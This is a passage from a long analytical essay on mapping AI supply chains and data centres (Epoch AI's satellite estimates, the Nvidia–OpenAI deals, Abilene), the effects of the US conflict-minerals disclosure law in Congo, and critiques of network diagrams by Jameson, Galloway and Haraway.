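Ecosystem Graphs, a project at Stanford University, records datasets, models and applications as nodes and links each one to those it depends on. These links have a much more precise meaning than most lines on the Echo map. Stable Diffusion is a good example of such dependencies because its makers were fairly open. The Aarhus researchers explain that the non-profit LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI network, to assemble web addresses of captioned images from pages collected by another non-profit, Common Crawl. Stable Diffusion learned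 from those images, and users have since built add-ons for it.

Someone who discovers private medical photographs in LAION's collection can follow the links forward to find models that may have been trained on them. The links also let a photographer whose work keeps appearing in a model's output trace the model back to its training data. A drawing of the whole industry doesn't help with either task.

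But a dependency record doesn't show who labelled the pictures or where the electricity came from. It also relies on companies disclosing what they used, so an AI company can keep its dependencies out of the record by not disclosing them.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh studied responsibility in similar chains, focusing on companies that buy AI as a service from cloud providers. A clinic might buy an appointment chatbot from a start-up that rents a model from OpenAI, which runs it on another company's servers. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the clinic may know only the start-up, and the start-up may know little about how OpenAI trained the model. Each company can then blame a supplier that its customer has never dealt with.

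These authors use "supply chain" for software, while Valdivia includes mines. In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) try to combine the two meanings. They divide the chain behind ChatGPT into infrastructure, preparation, deployment and e-waste, and find that a few companies control some of the stages. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the best AI chips, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines TSMC needs. By contrast, Nvidia's reports list 259 companies in its supply chain for tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Muldoon and colleagues also conclude that public information isn't enough to trace many of the links.

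### The circular deals

In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed more of Nvidia's hardware. News organisations soon drew diagrams of this and related deals. The arrows typically show Nvidia investing in OpenAI, OpenAI paying the cloud company Oracle for computing, and Oracle paying Nvidia for chips.

The diagrams give reason to question whether demand for chips is as strong as it looks. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer and the customer spends $7 billion of it on chips, the chipmaker can report $7 billion in sales. If the customer then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a major buyer.

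The arrows in these diagrams represent announced deals, taken mostly from company statements and press reports. An arrow may therefore stand for money already paid, a five-year contract or a plan that companies can still change. Adding up the amounts would be a mistake because it would combine payments with plans, and it would count the same money twice if OpenAI paid Oracle with funds from Nvidia.

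The loop also leaves out money from other sources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that investment spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Until then, the five companies' combined cash flow covered this spending, and much of that cash came from businesses such as advertising and ordinary cloud services. Some of it came from AI companies renting servers, so it wasn't entirely separate from the loop, but the boom clearly wasn't funded only by Nvidia's money circulating. A more useful diagram would draw each arrow's width in proportion to the sum and use different lines for payments and promises.

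### Measuring data centres from satellites

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub maps data centers. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it started with 13 sites in the United States and used satellite images and permits to check companies' claims. By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites, including some in other countries.

The method relies on the fact that almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Epoch's researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type and the number or size of its fans. They then calculate:

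computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard rate of 3 gallons a minute for 4,396 watts of cooling, that flow provides 211.7 megawatts, so the estimate was about 0.6 per cent too low.

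Other estimates are much less certain. Epoch first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It now expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin is too wide to establish which data centre is the biggest. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, ranks first by power at 1,037 megawatts, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis ranks second at 946, but a 10 per cent error could reverse their order. Colossus 2 is ahead in computing capacity.

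Another tracker, SemiAnalysis, ranks New Carlisle only fourth, according to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily work out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methods, though without much detail on how to analyse the satellite images.

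Epoch's map is also far from complete. In December 2026, Epoch estimated that the sites on the map had 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage is best in the United States, partly because many local governments there put permits online. The map can't show whether a town's residents wanted the data centre or who cleans it.

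### Electricity and water

Epoch's 96 sites can draw 19.6 gigawatts, including 15.1 for their computers. New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so the 96 sites would use about 103 to 137 terawatt-hours a year.

Epoch also reports that one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave does in ten seconds. For a 1,000-watt microwave, that is under 3 watt-hours. A billion queries a day would need an average of less than 120 megawatts, a small fraction of the total. Most of the electricity must therefore go to other uses, such as training models, generating video and running agents that work for hours. The Echo map had no figures for dividing a system's total among its uses.

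Water use is harder to estimate because it depends on the cooling system. Estampa gives a range of 4 to 9 litres per kilowatt-hour, which it attributes to Google. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, probably uses far less than the 79 to 178 million litres a day that this range would imply if its computers drew their full 824 megawatts. Epoch identified the site's cooling units as air-cooled chillers, which need more electricity but don't evaporate water as cooling towers do.

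A United Nations University report, covered by the Mail & Guardian, estimates that the water footprint of AI-driven data centres could meet the yearly domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. Even at a bare 20 litres per person a day, that is 9.5 trillion litres a year. If all of Epoch's sites used water at Estampa's highest rate, their computers would need at most about 1 trillion litres a year. Doubling that to account for sites Epoch hasn't covered would still leave the total far below the UN figure. That figure must include much more than cooling water, probably also the water that power stations use, so not all of it flows through data centres.

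### From a chip to Abilene to OpenAI

Abilene is a good site for following one chain because many people have studied it. Epoch has six sources on its power, including direct reports and estimates based on cooling equipment and chip counts. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Epoch's total for the site equals about eight buildings of that size.

Suppose the site uses Nvidia's B200 chips, in servers where each chip draws about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch's method multiplies this by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the equipment, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. The site's power would then supply nearly 400,000 chips. In 2023 the research firm TrendForce estimated that ChatGPT needed 30,000 GPUs, though of an older type. Epoch's cost model puts the whole site at about $31 billion, including $21 billion for servers and networking.

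| Link | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mine to smelter | No public record for a particular chip | Unknown |
| Smelter to Nvidia | 259 companies for four metals, but not which chips the metal went into | Documented for Nvidia, unknown for the chip |
| ASML to TSMC | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines | Documented |
| TSMC to Nvidia | TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's GPUs | Documented |
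| Nvidia to Abilene | Nearly 400,000 chips, calculated from power | Estimated |
| Oracle to OpenAI | Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI rents them | Documented |
| Abilene to a ChatGPT user | No public record of which site answers a request | Unknown |
| Abilene to a waste site | 80,000 to 130,000 chips a year, if they last three to five years | Amount estimated, destination unknown |

Valdivia, like Muldoon and colleagues, treats the 259 companies as miners, but reports of this kind list smelters and refiners. Valdivia's list of countries for tantalum includes Japan, which refines the metal but doesn't mine it. The mines are therefore at least one step further up the supply chain than her diagram suggests.

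The documented links mostly join large companies that had business reasons to announce them, and even these links are incomplete. OpenAI's use of the Abilene site is public, but at many other sites Epoch doesn't know who rents the computers or how much of the capacity they use, because the contracts are secret. Satellite images can help count the chillers on a building's roof, but finding out whose model runs inside requires a contract, a leak or information from someone who works there.

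## Does exposing a supply chain change it? The conflict minerals test

Much critical mapping depends on the assumption that once people can see a hidden harm, they can hold someone responsible for it. Joler relies on this when he explains systems and leaves it to others to change them. An exhibition is a poor test of the assumption because nobody knows what its visitors would have done if they hadn't seen it.

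A better test is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that the US Congress passed in July 2010. It required companies listed in the United States to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo or neighboring countries, and to publish their findings. Economists have since compared violence and infant deaths in the places the law affected most with those in similar places nearby.

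### Four metals and no ban

Armed groups in eastern Congo, and parts of the Congolese army, make money from mines by taxing or robbing the people who work there. Campaigners, mainly from the Enough Project and Global Witness, wanted to stop this income. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, quote Congressman Barney Frank as saying the purpose was to "cut off funding to people who kill people".

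The law doesn't forbid anyone to buy these metals. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported conflict only has to report it and faces no sanction. Supporters of the law expected bad publicity to discourage such purchases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

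Cobalt isn't one of the four metals the law covers, so the law never applied to the cobalt miner who earned a dollar a day, whose pay Crawford and Joler compared with Bezos's fortune.

### From the mine to the smelter

Miners in South Kivu dig up coltan, the ore that contains tantalum. If a mine has passed an inspection, someone bags its ore with an identifying tag, which stays on the bag as traders and an exporter handle it. A smelter or refiner extracts the tantalum, and another company uses it to make capacitors, small parts that store electricity. The capacitors go into circuit boards, which go into phones.

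The smelter is the best place to check this chain. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, explain that melting and refining destroy the mineral and chemical traits that could show where the ore came from. After that, a buyer can trace the metal only through paperwork. Auditors therefore examine a smelter's purchases, and if the smelter passes, companies further down the chain can treat its metal as conflict-free.

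There are also relatively few smelters. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calls them a "choke point" in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The law was very successful at mapping them. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) reports that companies named 1,041 smelters and refiners worldwide in the first years of reporting. Only about 180 had been publicly known before.

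A phone or chip company has to work backwards to the smelter by asking its suppliers, who ask their own suppliers. This is why Intel took more than four years to trace its tantalum. According to Crawford and Joler's Echo essay, Intel had more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries. Far fewer could have supplied tantalum, since many sold things like packaging and transport, but Intel still had to find out which ones did. It also had no contract with most of the companies between itself and the smelters, so it had little power to make them answer.

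Other companies have had the same trouble. GAO estimates that 42 per cent of companies that surveyed their suppliers for their 2023 reports did not get an answer from every supplier. Some suppliers list the smelters for everything they make, so a company can receive the names of smelters that had nothing to do with the parts it bought. Some electronic components also go back and forth between two or three factories before moving on.

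The evidence from the mine can be false too. Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used tagging scheme had allowed ore from uninspected mines, including some occupied by armed groups, to pass as ore from approved ones. A supply chain diagram based on those tags would have traced that ore to the wrong mine.

### What companies found out

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed reports, and GAO studied a random sample of 100. It estimates that 94 per cent of companies investigated their supply chains beyond a first inquiry. Of these, 62 per cent still couldn't tell whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. In GAO's review of the 2022 reports, the figure was 53 per cent. The samples are too small for this rise to be good evidence that tracing got worse, but there is no sign that it improved.

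After ten years of disclosure, only 15 per cent of the sampled companies that investigated further could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said no. These companies may have cleaned up their supply chains. But a company with something to hide could say that it couldn't determine the answer, as most companies did.

A court had also weakened the law. The original rule required companies to say if a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014 an appeals court held that this requirement violated their right to free speech. Companies still had to report, but shoppers lost the one statement they could easily have understood. SEC staff then said that companies needed an independent audit only if they chose to call their products conflict-free. Seven of the 1,017 companies filed one in 2023.

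### The boycott came first

The law's biggest effects began almost four years before any company filed a report. Many companies stopped buying from the whole region because investigating individual mines was expensive and uncertain, and Congo supplied only about 15 per cent of the world's coltan and a tiny share of its tin, tungsten and gold.

Section 1502 made this easier by requiring the US government to map the mines that armed groups controlled. The State Department published the map in 2011. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) reports that many companies decided not to buy from the mapped conflict zones at all. Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, had already banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. In April 2011 a coalition of electronics companies, including Apple and HP, stopped buying from smelters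 that couldn't prove their minerals were conflict-free. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, then left.

Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report that exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from Congo and its neighbours fell by 76 per cent. Up to 24 per cent of the trade moved to what they call legal havens, places whose laws make it hard to see who owns or trades what. These havens then exported more of the metals to countries where US companies had many suppliers. Some Congolese metal therefore probably still ended up in American products, but its origin was harder to trace than before. Prices at the mines fell by about 16 per cent, so miners who could still find a buyer earned less.

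### More battles around gold mines

To estimate the law's effect on violence, economists compared territories, which are roughly the size of US counties. Their basic calculation is:

effect = change in violence in targeted territories − change in violence in other territories

If the chance of a battle in a given month rose from 12 to 18 per cent in targeted territories and from 5 to 7 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 4 percentage points.

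Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, used an idea from the economist Mancur Olson to explain why the law might backfire. An armed group that stays at a mine and taxes it has a reason to keep the miners alive and working. If the mine stops making money, the group has less to lose by robbing nearby villages and leaving. Using data from 2004 to 2012, they found that the law made looting at least 143 per cent more likely. It also made battles more likely in territories with gold, which is easy to smuggle and was barely affected by the boycott.

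Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and extended it to 2015. Before the law, a targeted territory had a 12.7 per cent chance of at least one battle in any month. They found that the law raised this chance by 1.2 percentage points for every ten gold mines. The average targeted territory had 46.8 gold mines, which means an increase of 5.6 points, or 44 per cent. The same calculation gives increases of 51 per cent for looting and 28 per cent for violence against civilians. In territories without gold mines, none of the three rose significantly.

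These studies assume that violence in both groups of territories would have followed the same trend without the law. The trends were similar before 2010, which supports this assumption. But most of the 27 targeted territories are in North and South Kivu and Maniema, and M23, a rebel group with Rwandan support, took up arms in North Kivu in 2012. Experts told GAO that ethnic tensions, weak government and interference by neighbouring countries all contribute to the fighting. Violence from a rebellion that would have happened anyway could look like an effect of the law. Such a rebellion doesn't explain as easily why the increase was concentrated around gold.

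### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker and colleagues studied infant survival using a 2013 survey in which mothers said if and when their children had died. They compared villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the targeted zone with villages in the zone but further from such mines, and with villages near similar mines outside the zone.

They estimate that the law raised deaths in the first year of life from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, or by 143 per cent. (Parker and Vadheim's figure for looting is the same by coincidence.) The most likely reason is that families lost income. Around 785,000 people had worked in small-scale mining before the law, and mothers near the targeted mines became less likely to have goods such as bed nets, which protect children from malaria. Infant deaths didn't rise near gold mines, where work continued, but they did rise near mines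 that no armed group had controlled.

The estimate could be too high. Parker and colleagues attribute the fall in infant deaths near mines outside the zone to rising world prices. But exports from Katanga, which is mostly outside the zone, rose during the boycott. If buyers moved there because of the law, some of the gap between the two groups came from improvements in Katanga rather than harm in the Kivus.

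Still, the conclusion would change only if the effect were much smaller. Parker and colleagues calculate that the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events near a baby's village in the baby's first year to offset the extra deaths. Only 29 of the 7,697 babies in the study had enough violence nearby for that to be possible.

### Did things improve after 2014?

The main opposing evidence comes from Baik and colleagues. They argue that earlier studies measured the reaction to the law's passage, and that its disclosure requirements could take effect only once companies began filing in 2014. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared conflict from 2010 to 2019 in mining and non-mining areas, both inside and outside the countries the law covers. After 2014, conflict in the covered countries' mining areas fell by about 35 per cent relative to the other areas.

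This result is less relevant to the boycott than it looks, because it comes from large industrial mines and most miners in eastern Congo dig by hand. So Baik and colleagues also studied small mines there. They found that conflict fell in territories with many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and found weak evidence that it rose in those with many gold mines.

Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*, reply that a study starting in 2010 has almost no data from before the law. Suppose a territory had 100 violent events a year before 2010, 150 during the boycott and 120 after companies began to file. Baik and colleagues' method would show a fall of 20 per cent, although violence was still 20 per cent higher than before the law. Both sides could therefore be right, since disclosure may have undone some of the damage that the threat of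 it had caused.

Rockmore and colleagues' figures, which run to 2022, show no visible change in 2014. The researchers estimate that the law made violence 69 per cent more likely in targeted territories with an average number of gold mines, and they find no clear effect of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Their study supports GAO's finding that the rule hasn't reduced violence, but it isn't independent confirmation because its model and data are nearly the same as GAO's.

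Rockmore and colleagues also object that the sources for the violence records changed. A new monitoring project, the Kivu Security Tracker, was the only source for 6 per cent of the recorded events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38 per cent in 2018. This change would make violence seem to rise, so it hardly explains why Baik and colleagues found a fall. One of Rockmore and colleagues' own tests partly supports that finding. In their table, violence is less likely in the targeted territories with the fewest and the most tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though they mistakenly describe this as an increase in the text.

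Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, studied all the countries the law covers, starting from 2010, and found no evidence that conflict had fallen across them. In Congo, the probability of conflict roughly doubled.

The SEC also disputed GAO's conclusions, partly because GAO blamed the SEC's rule for effects that began when Congress passed the act. GAO answered that companies and governments had acted in anticipation of the rule. That is a good reason to start the analysis in 2010, but it also means that most of this research is about what happens when companies fear exposure and leave, and much less of it is about what happens when the public reads their reports.

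The law may have done some of what campaigners wanted at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A 2014 report cited by Parker and colleagues found that armed groups and the army had left 67 per cent of the mines surveyed. A 2023 survey described by GAO found armed interference at 35 per cent of mines for these three metals and 55 per cent of gold mines. But an armed group that leaves a mine can earn money elsewhere. In 2022 M23 was making about $27,000 a month by taxing people carrying goods through a single border crossing.

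### The law since then

Stoop and colleagues state in their abstract that President Trump suspended the law in 2017, but in the article they describe only a leaked draft of an order. More than 1,000 companies filed reports every year from 2014 to 2023. SEC staff did announce in 2017 that they wouldn't recommend action against companies that left out the fuller investigation. The announcement didn't bind the SEC, but some companies took it to mean that nobody would enforce the rule. In June 2024 a review of the rule was still on the SEC's long-term agenda.

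European laws have stronger penalties. France's 2017 law can make companies liable for harm linked to poor checks on their suppliers, and companies can face fines and lose public contracts under Germany's 2021 law. Since 2021 the EU has required importers of the four metals to check their sources. In 2024 it adopted a much broader directive on human rights and environmental damage in supply chains, but governments soon worried about the cost to business.

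In 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies mainly check their direct suppliers. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin warned that this would make avoidance easier. A phone company's direct supplier might be an assembly plant, several steps from a smelter. They also argued that the American rule was affordable, costing each company €30,000 to €70,000 a year once the systems were in place.

The EU agreed on the final cuts in December 2025 and adopted them in early 2026. Companies can still look beyond their direct suppliers and focus on the most likely problems, but they no longer have to map their supply chains comprehensively. The directive now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It no longer includes a common EU rule on civil liability, and companies have until July 2029 to comply.

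### Seeing a system and governing it

Crawford had already questioned the assumption behind this kind of law. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), she and the communication scholar Mike Ananny argue that people who can see inside a system don't necessarily understand it, and that those who do may still have no power to change it. They were writing about algorithms, but several of their points also apply to minerals.

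Ananny and Crawford note that disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Someone buying a phone would have to read a company's SEC filing, look up its smelters and then probably learn that the company couldn't determine where its tantalum came from. They add that an organisation can hide important facts among unimportant ones, as a supplier does, even if unintentionally, when it lists every smelter it has ever used. They also note that systems change after someone has looked inside them, which was one of Joler's reasons for doubting that transparency would help with Facebook's algorithms.

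Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as inside it. For minerals, that would have meant asking what miners would live on if the buyers left, and how armed groups would replace the money. Some of the law's critics did ask this. Ananny and Crawford also warn that disclosure can fail because nobody has the power to act on it, but in this case the electronics companies had that power, and many used it to stop buying from Congo.

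Less research has examined when disclosure works. *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (Maciá, 2023) notes that few studies have tested whether disclosure laws put pressure on companies at all. Baik and colleagues found that companies moved further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their filings, and that smelters gained customers after they were certified. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (She, 2022) studied a California law that makes companies describe how they check their suppliers for human rights abuses. It found that the suppliers' record improved, and improved more when campaign groups put more pressure on the companies.

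Disclosure seems to work better when someone who can damage a company's reputation reads the reports. It also helps if the company can make a specific improvement, such as changing to a certified smelter. Legal trade also has to be able to compete with smuggling, which is particularly hard for gold because taxes, fees and transport for legal exports from small Congolese mines cost an estimated 12 to 19 per cent of the gold's value, depending on the province.

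Even then, miners benefit only if the buyers stay. The State Department's map showed companies which region to avoid, while a list of certified smelters gave them a way to keep buying Congolese tin.

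## What a diagram can and cannot say about power

A list of certified smelters is useful to a phone company because it answers a question the company already has. The big diagrams cover far more ground, and it is often harder to say which question they answer. They use the same basic form, labels joined by lines, for very different purposes:

| Diagram | Subject | What a link means | Main evidence | Size or weight | Time | Who acts |
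|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They Rule | Company boards | Two boards share a director | Company filings | Number of board seats | Boards in one year | Directors |
| Facebook Algorithmic Factory | How Facebook sorts users for advertisers | Data passes to the next step | Published policies, patents and guesses | Not shown | Sources from several years, drawn as one moment | Facebook's software |
| Echo map | One device, from mine to dump | Materials, goods or data move on | Other people's research on typical supply chains | Average pay | The life of the device | Amazon, its suppliers and the user |
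| Nooscope | Machine learning | Information passes to the next step | Technical literature and published examples | Not shown | Steps in training and use | Engineers, labellers and algorithms |
| New Extractivism | Theories about platforms | One idea leads to another | Philosophy and media theory | Not shown | A story, plus a comparison of two eras | Platforms, with a captive user |
| Calculating Empires | Technology and power since 1500 | Often only that two entries are close together | Books, patents and historical objects | Not shown | Five centuries, from bottom to top | Mostly states, companies and inventors |

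Even the Echo map, which gives people's pay, doesn't show how much metal, money or data moves along a line.

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. This definition compares what B does with what B would have done otherwise, and a diagram usually shows only the first. A line from a phone company to a factory shows that the company buys from the factory. To tell which has power over the other, a reader also has to know which would suffer more if the buying stopped.

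### Finding one's place in the world economy

The most influential argument for drawing such pictures anyway comes from the American literary critic Fredric Jameson. His 1984 essay *Postmodernism, or the Cultural Logic of Late Capitalism* draws on the urban planner Kevin Lynch's research into how people picture the cities they live in. Lynch found that residents of places with few landmarks, such as Jersey City, couldn't form a mental map of the city or of their own position in it. Jameson thinks most people now have the same trouble with the world economy.

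His smaller-scale example is the Bonaventure Hotel in Los Angeles. Its four towers were so symmetrical that visitors got lost in the lobby and were unlikely to find the same shop twice. The hotel put up colour-coded signs, and the shopkeepers cut their prices in despair.

Jameson argued that people experience only a small part of the economy that shapes their lives. If they can't connect their experience to the rest of it, they misjudge their situation, like people in rich countries who believe that industry and social classes have disappeared because the factories are now somewhere else. He thought this confusion keeps them from acting together. His remedy was "cognitive mapping", a new kind of political art that would give people a sense of their place in the global system.

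The first premise is plainly true and the second is plausible. The third is weaker, because people often organise without a picture of the whole system. Warehouse workers who want longer breaks need to know who sets the breaks and how many colleagues would join a strike, but they don't need to know where the cobalt comes from.

Jameson thought the world economy could be understood, and he credited the economist Ernest Mandel with a rich account of it. But he thought nobody could yet represent it in a way that connected this abstract knowledge to a person's own position. A diagram can therefore be full of correct information and still fail as a cognitive map. By this standard the Echo map does fairly well, because it puts a person speaking to the device at the top, where an Echo owner can start. Calculating Empires has no such starting point.

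Jameson also called conspiracy theory a "degraded attempt" to think about the system as a whole. A conspiracy theorist is right that distant forces affect people's lives, but replaces a complicated system with a few plotters. A chart of club memberships and shared directors makes it easy to do the same.

Jameson wasn't sure the art he wanted was possible, and he gave no instructions for making it. Chatterjee (2025), in *Negative Totalization*, complains that literary and cultural critics now often use Jameson's term for rather narrow methods and have lost the riskier, more imaginative idea. The complaint could also apply to network diagrams, which are a fairly narrow method.

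### Does seeing come before acting?

The philosopher Alberto Toscano and the translator and lawyer Jeff Kinkle took up Jameson's idea after the 2008 financial crisis, when many artists were trying to depict capitalism. Their book *Cartographies of the Absolute* (2015) discusses films, photographs and television series as well as Lombardi's drawings. According to McLauchlan's review, Toscano and Kinkle argue that people need this kind of mapping to intervene knowingly in society.

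They sounded less certain in a later interview, Kunstkritikk's *What Does it Mean to Represent Capital Today?* Toscano distinguishes things that somebody hides, such as a secret military base, from capitalism, which is hard to see because it is a system. He says the difficulty would remain even if there were no tax havens and every company's records were public. The price of copper, for example, is public, but no document shows how a change in that price will close a workshop in one country and reopen a mine in another.

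If Toscano is right, exposure can't be the whole purpose of a diagram of capitalism. He also doubts the scheme "step one, represent; step two, act". In his view, people often do something first and learn how a system works from the reaction. He mentions the hobbyists who helped uncover the CIA's secret prisoner flights. They recorded every flight they could and were annoyed by gaps in their lists, but they weren't looking for a crime.

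Most smelters became publicly known only after the conflict minerals law made companies question their suppliers.

In Public Seminar's *Cognitive Mapping* (2015), the media theorist McKenzie Wark argues that Jameson's cognitive map turns people into spectators. In Wark's account, theorists already know what capitalism is, artists illustrate it, and the public is supposed to look at the result and then act, but never does. Wark thinks that seeing and acting grow or weaken together. Toscano and Kinkle had written that capitalism is hard to picture because it has no obvious command centre, but Wark replies that this is a problem mainly for theorists who would like to run one.

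The best answer to Wark is that people need some picture to start from, even if it is wrong. Strikers who don't know that their factory belongs to a larger group may be surprised when the owner moves their work to another plant. A map also doesn't have to be finished, as Lombardi's redrawn versions show. Wark's criticism is stronger against a huge map that its makers would struggle to change.

A map's political use also depends on where people see it. In the Kunstkritikk interview, Kinkle recalls the critic Brian Holmes's account of how anti-globalisation activists in the early 2000s drew the world system to teach protesters about it, and how similar drawings then moved into art galleries. An activist at a planning meeting can point to a company on the chart and suggest picketing its office, but a gallery visitor who is just as angry has nobody to plan with.

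### If every network looks the same

The American media theorist Alexander Galloway makes a more basic objection in *The Interface Effect*, arguing that the form itself can't show power. He begins with a slide about American strategy in Afghanistan that *The New York Times* put on its front page. The slide joins 120 phrases, such as "Insurgents" and "Tribal Governance", with scores of arrows. General McChrystal, the American commander, reportedly joked, "When we understand that slide, we'll have won the war."

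Unlike the critical diagrams, the slide uses larger type for more important items and seven colours to separate categories such as the government, the population and the insurgents. It is still baffling, so marking importance is not enough to make a crowded diagram clear.

Galloway then argues that data have no necessary visual form. Somebody has to invent rules for turning numbers into shapes, so a picture of data shows those rules before anything else. One would therefore expect the pictures to vary greatly, but he also claims that "only one visualization has ever been made of an information network". Maps of the internet, nerve cells and the war all show the same cloud of hubs and spokes. A viewer learns that things cluster, but not who is left out of the network or who works in it without pay.

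The second claim is an exaggeration. The first maps of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, put computers in roughly the right places in the United States. Burrington explains in *Effortless Slippage* that mapmakers switched to something like a circuit diagram as the number of computers grew, and that a 1996 magazine map divided the internet into zones of interest. A reader can find a computer's rough location on the first maps and government websites on the magazine map.

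Diagrams that look alike can still be useful. The London Underground map consists of nodes and links, and millions of people understand it. Passengers come to it with a specific question, how to get from one station to another, and a line always means that a train runs there. On the Echo map, by contrast, a line can mean a shipment of metal or a stream of voice recordings, and most viewers don't come with a question.

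Galloway concedes that Lombardi and Bureau d'études can reveal systems of power and may help teach and mobilise people. He attributes this to their research rather than to the form of their diagrams. That seems right, and it fits the finding that a computer can draw false data in Lombardi's style.

A network diagram shows the links that exist, so it hides the power people exercise by refusing a link. When electronics companies stopped buying minerals from eastern Congo, miners lost their income. A supply-chain map made the following year would have shown that decision, the companies' most powerful act, only as a missing line.

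Galloway's claim that density overwhelms people rests on his own reading of the slide and a general's joke. Researchers could easily test it by giving the Echo map to one group, the essay to a second and a simple chart of ten links to a third, then asking everyone a week later what a smelter does and who owns the recordings. If the first group remembered mainly that the system was enormous, that would support his claim. The map might also succeed in a different way, by making people curious enough to read the essay.

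### The view from nowhere

A map of the whole planet also raises the question of where the mapmaker is standing. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She gives the example of a book for the National Geographic Society's centenary that presented pictures of the outer planets as snapshots, although computers had reassembled them from digital signals and enhanced their colours. Readers could feel that they were simply looking at Jupiter and forget the instruments and choices that produced the picture.

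Haraway argues that everyone sees from some position, with particular eyes or instruments. If people hide their position, nobody can hold them responsible for what they got wrong or left out. She concludes that partial views from a known position are more objective than views that hide their position.

Haraway also rejects relativism, which she considers another version of the same trick, because somebody who says that all views are equally good avoids answering for any of them. She sees good reason to trust views from below, since people at the bottom are more likely to notice what the powerful deny. But she warns against romanticising these views and says they need critical examination too.

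Haraway also writes that people need "an earth-wide network of connections", so her criticism need not apply to every large map. In *Alexa's Body*, Johannes Bruder, an anthropologist of design and technology, praises the Echo map for showing something like this. He thinks its strength is that it joins seemingly unrelated kinds of exploitation into one body in which each has a function. A view limited to the mine or the living room would not show how they are connected.

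Whether someone can trace a diagram's mistakes to a person and a source matters more than whether it takes a god's-eye view. Epoch AI uses satellite images to study data centres, but it publishes its method and has corrected its mistakes. Calculating Empires has no list of sources, so a mistake in it would be harder to trace.

### Workers as hazards

Haraway also writes that the people whom researchers study should appear as agents, not as a resource. Supply-chain diagrams rarely show them this way. In their notes on factories on the Echo map, Crawford and Joler rightly list crowded dormitories, illegal working hours, exposure to dust and a risk of attempted suicide. But the map's triangles of production include owners and no unions, so a viewer sees very little of what workers do about these serious problems.

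Leaving out workers' power to refuse makes a diagram less accurate as well as less respectful. Suppose two warehouses have the same owner, ship the same goods and pay the same wage. In one, the staff have a contract that lets them refuse unsafe work. In the other, anyone who refuses is fired. Both would look the same on the diagram, although the staff in the first have much more power.

Pay is a poor guide to how much leverage workers have. If 40 crane operators unload every container at a port, they can delay thousands of Echos by stopping work for a week. A much better-paid engineer may have no such leverage if the company can replace her within days.

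Bruder describes Amazon warehouse workers who have fooled the sensors that measure their productivity and have together resisted new surveillance tools. He argues that making users aware of distant, exhausted workers "will not suffice", and wants interface designers to disrupt the smooth experience that hides this labour. The idea is appealing, but Amazon would have to approve the design, and people would probably stop using a speaker that mentioned the warehouse whenever they asked about the weather.

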